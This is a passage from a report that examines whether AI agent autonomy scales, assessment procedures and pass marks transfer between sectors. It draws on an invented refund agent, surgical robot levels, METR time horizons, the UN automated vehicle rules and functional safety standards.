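It also matters whose work counts as an intervention. Suppose an engineer notices Agent B's mistakes and spends two hours adding a rule about bundles to its instructions, which brings its success rate back to 95%. No clerk stepped in on any request, so Agent B would look as independent as Agent A in a log of interventions on requests. But the engineer's two hours were also an intervention, because they were spent correcting the system's work, and the shop will need the engineer again the next time something changes.

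## What the evidence says about transfer

A shop that starts selling bundles slightly changes the conditions its refund agent works in. A hospital or airline that bought the same agent would change them far more, and would want to know whether the shop's certificate still applied. Supporters of one scale and supporters of separate scales disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "standard". A standard has at least four layers, and one can transfer to a new sector without the others.

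| Layer | What it settles | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What the words mean | An "intervention" includes a correction the next morning |
| Assessment procedure | How an assessor gathers evidence | Read the payment tool's code, send test requests, then check three months of records |
| Scale | Which arrangement gets which grade | Level 4 if clerks only resolve blocked cases and approve large payments |
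| Pass mark | How good is good enough | 98 of every 100 decisions match the policy |

A layer has transferred if people in another sector can use it unchanged and mean the same thing by it.

### Vocabulary and the law

Labels for levels of autonomy have moved easily between sectors. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* traces the levels for surgical robots to those for self-driving vehicles, and Zhu and colleagues later borrowed from both for medical agents. The labels don't always keep their meaning, since a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over and Zhu and colleagues' Level 3 agent mostly works without one.

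Questions about functions have kept their meaning better across sectors. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a 2017 technical report on medical equipment, describes a machine's degree of autonomy by four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Endsley and Kaber used nearly the same four in their 1999 levels of automation. A shop manager could answer questions about all four for a system that handles refunds.

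The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies across sectors, relies on shared vocabulary. Article 3 defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and a recital explains that such systems have some independence from human involvement. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude only systems that work entirely through manual human involvement. This part of the definition therefore distinguishes only between some autonomy and no autonomy, despite the word "levels", and the refund agent meets it whether a clerk confirms every payment or none.

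Annex XIII of the Act uses the term differently. It lists what the Commission considers when deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, including the model's size, number of users and evaluation results. Those evaluations may cover the model's "level of autonomy and scalability". This implies that models can differ in how autonomous they are, but the Act sets out no grades, unit or test. The annex also treats autonomy as a property of a model, not of its deployment.

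Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, their level of autonomy and the context in which people use them. A hospital and a shop could therefore agree on an agent's level of autonomy and still have to provide different amounts of oversight.

### One agent in three workplaces

Suppose a shop, a hospital and an airline use the refund agent with the same model, harness and rule for when to call a person. Each connects the agent to its own records and written policy. The shop's agent pays refunds, the hospital's refunds patients who overpaid, and the airline's corrects clerical errors in aircraft maintenance records, such as a mistyped part number. Each agent prepares a decision on 95 of every 100 requests and passes the other five to a person, who spends ten minutes on each.

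The agent works under different rules in each place. The shop lets it make payments without human approval. At the hospital, a billing clerk spends three minutes confirming any refund on a bill that an insurer partly paid. In the United States, a maintenance entry must carry the signature and certificate number of the person who approves the work, so a qualified engineer at the airline spends four minutes checking and signing each correction. The figures are invented.

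| Per 100 requests | Online shop | Hospital billing | Aircraft records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions the agent prepares | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Of these, decisions a person must confirm | 0 | 30 | 95 |
| Cases passed to a person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Human work with the agent | 50 minutes | 140 minutes | 430 minutes |
| Human work without the agent | 400 minutes | 800 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Share of the work left to people | 12.5% | 17.5% | 43% |

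The agent's grade depends on who must approve a decision before it takes effect. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the agent is at Level 8 in the shop if it pays and reports only when a clerk asks. It is at Level 5 in the airline because nothing happens until the engineer approves. The hospital has both arrangements. The agent's ability is the same in all three, so a certificate that gave the software a single level would be wrong in at least one of them.

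Feng and colleagues' scale does not capture the difference. At Level 4, the user resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions, as the shop's clerks, the hospital's clerks and the airline's engineer all do. The agent is therefore at Level 4 in all three settings, even though the airline's staff still do 43% of the work.

The airline's agent is the least autonomous if the assessor asks about approval, but the order changes if she asks about fallback, which separates Levels 3 and 4 on the driving scale. The shop can hold a payment with little risk to itself, and the airline can keep the aircraft on the ground, which is expensive but safe. At the hospital, an unsettled bill may go to a debt collector while the agent waits. That agent would be at Level 3 unless the hospital also froze the debt, which makes it the least autonomous of the three on fallback.

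A defender of one scale can reply that the grades should differ because the three organisations arranged the work differently. That reply works well for approval, because an assessor can establish in any sector whether a person has to confirm a decision. It is weaker for fallback, because judging whether a fallback is safe takes knowledge of the sector. Someone who knows refunds but not hospital billing would probably call a held payment safe, though in hospital billing it may not be.

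### What happened when surgeons borrowed the levels

Surgical robots are the clearest example of a scale that moved from one sector to another. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 database records and found 49 robots that the FDA had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They adapted earlier surgical scales, including Yang's, and gave each robot the highest level that any of its capabilities reached.

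| Level | What the robot does | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's direct, continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Proposes plans for the patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Selects the best plan itself and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 | n/a |
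| 5 | Plans and performs the whole operation without approval | 0 | n/a |

The review shows that people can apply a six-level scale in surgery, but it doesn't show that different people would assign the same levels. One researcher screened the records and identified the robots, partly from makers' websites, and the paper describes no check by a second grader. In such a check, the percentage of matching grades could be misleading because 42 of the 49 robots are at Level 1. A second grader who assigned levels at random in the same proportions would still match the first on about 75% of the robots. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would reach 0.6 only if they agreed on about 90%.

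Makers' websites are a doubtful source for another reason. Lee and colleagues found three robots whose makers advertised machine learning that their FDA summaries didn't mention. The review couldn't establish why, but a grader who relied on the websites might grade those robots higher than one who relied on the FDA's documents.

Published papers also disagree about the level of robots that mill bone for hip and knee implants. Lee and colleagues put one such robot, the TSolution One, at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0* says robots that do this work perform a "level-4 action", because the robot removes the bone itself while the surgeon supervises. Under Lee and colleagues' definitions, the grade depends on who made the plan, even if the tool moves identically. A robot that mills to a surgeon's plan is at Level 2, one that proposes plans is at Level 3, and one that selects the best plan is at Level 4.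 A hospital manager would therefore conclude from *Surgery 4.0* that Level 4 surgical machines are already in use, and from Lee and colleagues that none are.

The levels also had little bearing on the FDA's decisions. The agency treated all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices and cleared 44 because they were substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. Since 2015 it has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the surgeon remains in control and the machines have no autonomy. Lee and colleagues think regulators should recognise levels, but they accept that risk depends on the operation. A Level 2 robot near an artery may need more scrutiny than a Level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles.

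### Time horizons outside software

Supporters of a common unit can point to METR's time horizon. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an early attempt to apply it beyond the original tasks. METR mostly reused published scores and estimates of how long people need for each task, so the results are rougher than its own measurements. They cover models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, so they are now out of date.

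| Domain in 2025 | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and programming | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving with Tesla's driver-assistance software | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

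A model with a time horizon of 100 minutes in programming might manage only one or two minutes of work with a mouse. Part of the gap came from inaccurate mouse clicks rather than poor planning. More than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on one computer-use benchmark involved such clicks. METR also cautioned that its benchmarks mostly covered things AI does relatively well and left out most of the skills used in management and nursing.

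More recent evidence still shows a gap between domains. In January 2026, one of the original research's main authors, writing for METR (2026), put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that software results benefit from four conditions that software happens to meet, so they don't measure reliable autonomy in general. The paper links progress to how easily a computer can verify the work. By that reasoning, an AI model should improve faster at refunds, where software can compare each payment with the policy, than at judging from a photo whether an aircraft part is worn.

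Growth rates look more alike than the horizons do, at least in related fields. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the models' 80% time horizon. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this horizon doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. On the same basis, it calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks.

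| What the researchers measured | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly software tasks, 50% success | 196 days | Since 2019 |
| Cyber tasks, 80% success | 4.7 months | Since late 2024 |
| Offensive cyber tasks, 50% success | 5.7 months | Since 2024 |
| Tasks in several domains, with no written reasoning allowed | 373 days | Not directly comparable |

The software figure comes from the enlarged task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January. The offensive cyber figure comes from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that timed ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The figure without written reasoning comes from *Think Fast* (2026), whose noisy per-domain results suggest that growth rates also vary.

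The similar rates for software and cyber tasks are weak evidence of transfer, because the two fields share many skills and METR's suite contains cybersecurity tasks. AISI's estimate is also out of date, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

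#### When hours don't measure difficulty

METR uses a slope, β, to check that longer tasks are harder for models. Each time a task's length doubles, the odds of failure are multiplied by e^β. β averages about 0.6 in METR's software tasks, so a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks. METR excluded a benchmark if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25. At a β of 0.25, the same model would succeed on 44% of two-hour tasks.

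The refund agent could easily fall below that line. Suppose it decides 96% of requests correctly when they take a clerk two minutes, and 95% when they take 20 minutes. Its β would be about 0.07. If an assessor extended the curve to 50% success, she would get a horizon of more than 100 million years of clerks' work. The horizon would be that long because the agent's mistakes don't depend much on how long a clerk would take, not because the agent is nearly perfect. METR found something similar in questions about videos, and notes that the price of a freelance coding job didn't predict whether OpenAI's models would succeed at it.

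The driving figure uses the same unit as the software horizons, but the unit means something different. For Tesla's software, METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If a car disengages at random once every 60 minutes on average, it has a 50% chance of driving for about 42 minutes (60 × ln 2) without a disengagement. That horizon measures how long the car can go without a person taking over, whereas a software horizon measures how hard the tasks are. A law that required "a one-hour horizon" would therefore set a standard of independence for cars but a standard of ability for programming agents.

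*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, concludes that nobody can generalise the method until more benchmarks report how long people take. Those times would let assessors check the slope in each sector, but they would still need to count human help separately.

### How the UN checks automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules include a shared method for validating such vehicles. The method combines several kinds of evidence, each of which makes up for a weakness in another. Simulation covers thousands of rare situations cheaply but may be unrealistic. On a track, testers can stage hazards for a real car, but only a few.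 Public roads are realistic, but an assessor may wait months for anything unusual to happen.

| Part of the method | For vehicles | What it might look like for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An auditor checks how the maker manages safety throughout the system's life | Check who can change the payment limit and who approves a new version |
| Simulation | The car drives in virtual traffic, using tools whose realism the maker has to demonstrate | Send requests from invented customers |
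| Track tests | The real car meets staged hazards | Have staff pose as dishonest customers on a private copy |
| Real-world trials | The car drives in real traffic | Let the agent answer real customers while a clerk checks each payment |
| Monitoring in service | The maker reports on performance, and the car stores safety data | Compare payments, handovers and reversals every month |

The outline transfers well, as the last column suggests. Britain already used safety cases for nuclear plants when it required offshore operators to write them after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, and Feng and colleagues' autonomy case adapts the idea to AI agents. The list of situations to test has to change with the sector, because a test involving a child running into the road has no use in a billing office, where the equivalent might be two patients with the same name and date of birth.

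The UN rules also show that an identical procedure doesn't guarantee that one country will accept another's certificate. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted the same text under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a maker can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks. The 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China used, doesn't include mutual acceptance. China's mandatory standard adds detail to the global rules, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

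Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said in June that they would take effect in about a month, while the secretary of the working party behind them expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object to a new regulation. Either way, there isn't yet a record of vehicles approved under the rules that would show whether the method catches unsafe ones.

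The rules cover systems that do all the driving, but not those that only assist a driver. They don't depend on exact autonomy levels. To pass, a vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

### A precedent in functional safety

Engineers have already tried to make one safety standard serve many industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. It covers electronic and software systems that prevent accidents, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Several industries wrote their own versions of it, including IEC 61511 for chemical plants and refineries, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

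The sector versions of IEC 61508 kept its vocabulary and procedure. In each one, engineers identify hazards, decide how reliable each safety function must be, design it to that target, verify the result and keep checking it after changes. Most versions also kept the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). The car industry replaced them with automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D.

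The safety grades in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 don't convert one to one. IEC 61508 gives each safety integrity level (SIL) a range of dangerous failures per hour for functions in continuous use, while ISO 26262 sets targets for random hardware failures.

| Dangerous failures per hour | General grade | Car grade with a target in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | None |
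| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | None |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C (below 1 in 10 million) |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | ASIL D (below 1 in 100 million) |

By these numbers, ASIL D looks like SIL 4, and ASIL B and C look the same as each other. Yet engineers usually treat ASIL D as roughly equal to SIL 3, because its rules for developing software and checking the work are closer to that level's. The conversion therefore depends on which requirements engineers compare.

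More fundamentally, the grades measure different things. In a chemical plant, engineers often set the grade by how much risk a safety function must remove. If a tank would rupture once in 10 years without a safety valve, and the company will tolerate one rupture in 20,000 years, the valve has to cut the risk by a factor of 2,000. It may then fail at most 1 in 2,000 times it is needed, which is SIL 3.

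Car engineers score a hazard on how severe the injuries would be (up to 3), how often drivers are in the situation (up to 4) and how hard it would be for them to avoid harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Sudden full braking on a busy motorway might score 3 + 4 + 3 and get D. If most drivers could keep control, the last score would drop to 2 and the grade to C. The grade therefore depends partly on the driver's ability to recover, much as a Level 3 driving feature depends on a person to take over.

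IEC 61508 is encouraging for people who want a common core with sector versions, since its terms and methods have lasted for more than 25 years. But its safety grades use a failure rate per hour, which means the same in a refinery and a railway signal, so engineers can use it to check part of one grade against another. Autonomy levels have no agreed equivalent. The nearest candidate is the share of work left to people, but nobody has tied a level to it.

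### Why pass marks stay local

METR wrote in a January note that some tasks are worth handing to AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Every sector can use the same rule to set its required success rate, weighing the expected loss from a mistake against the cost of asking a person. The table applies this rule to the three workplaces, again with invented costs.

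| Workplace | Cost of asking | Cost of a mistake | Highest acceptable error rate | Error-free decisions needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | $2 | $40 | 5% | 59 |
| Hospital billing | $10 | $500 | 2% | 149 |
| Aircraft records | $30 | $20,000 | 0.15% | 1,996 |

The last column uses the same 95% confidence as earlier calculations. An agent that passed in the shop after 59 correct decisions would need nearly 34 times as many to qualify for the airline's records. An airline would put the cost of a mistake that endangered passengers well above $20,000, so decisions with that risk would require even more. Time horizons won't provide evidence of such high reliability soon. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

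The UN's standard for vehicles, "as good as a competent person", could also work in every sector. But each sector would first have to measure the error rate of its own people, because competent clerks and competent aircraft engineers make mistakes at very different rates.

### What agent certificates cover in 2026

Proposals for AI agents so far cover some layers but not others. In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which concentrates on how agents work together and how to secure and identify them. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. This work would help an airline check that the agent changing a record is the one it approved, and establish what that agent is authorised to change, but it doesn't grade how much the agent does alone.

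Commercial certificates cover the procedure and, to some extent, the pass mark. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines audits with insurance, runs a certification scheme for agents called AIUC-1. Auditors check security, safety, reliability and other controls, and testers repeat technical tests while the certificate is valid. A hospital can learn from a certificate that somebody tested the agent, but the certificate doesn't include an autonomy level. ISO/IEC 42001, an older standard that certification bodies already use for audits, covers how a company manages its AI, not what any one agent does.

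The Agentic Trust Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance published on its blog in February 2026, ranks agents from "intern" to "principal" and promotes them after they perform well at the lower level. This resembles *ARC*'s requirement for more supervised hours at each level, and it suits a single employer. The rank is less useful when an agent is moved to a different job. A "senior" refund agent has shown that it can apply a shop's policy, but a hospital has no reason to accept that rank without watching the agent handle insurers.

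### A test that could show transfer

Neither the surgical review nor the 2019 survey of engineers could show that a scale transfers, because neither had people from different sectors grade the same systems. An experiment could do this at modest cost.

1. Researchers choose 60 systems, 20 each from shops, hospitals and aviation, spread evenly over the five levels of one scale.
2. They describe each system in the same form: its task, its operating domain, which decisions people confirm, and what happens if nobody answers.
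3. Six assessors, two from each sector, grade all 60 without consulting each other.
4. The researchers compare agreement between assessors from the same sector with agreement between assessors from different ones.
5. They measure, for a month, how much of the work each system leaves to people.

Spreading the systems evenly across the levels lowers chance agreement to about 20%, so a kappa of 0.6 would mean that pairs of assessors agreed on about 68% of the systems. If pairs from the same sector reached 0.7 and pairs from different sectors 0.65, assessors could use the scale across sectors. If the mixed pairs reached only 0.3, each profession would be interpreting the levels differently, and the researchers could look for the cause in the descriptions that assessors disagreed about. If mixed pairs disagreed more than same-sector pairs about fallback but not about approval, the result would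 match the refund example.

A buyer needs more than agreement among assessors, because they can agree on a grade that predicts nothing. The share of work left to people at each level should also be similar in all three sectors, or at least differ less between sectors than between levels. The refund agent in the invented example would fail this part of the test, because assessors could all place it at Level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale even though it would leave people 12.5% of the work in the shop and 43% in the airline.
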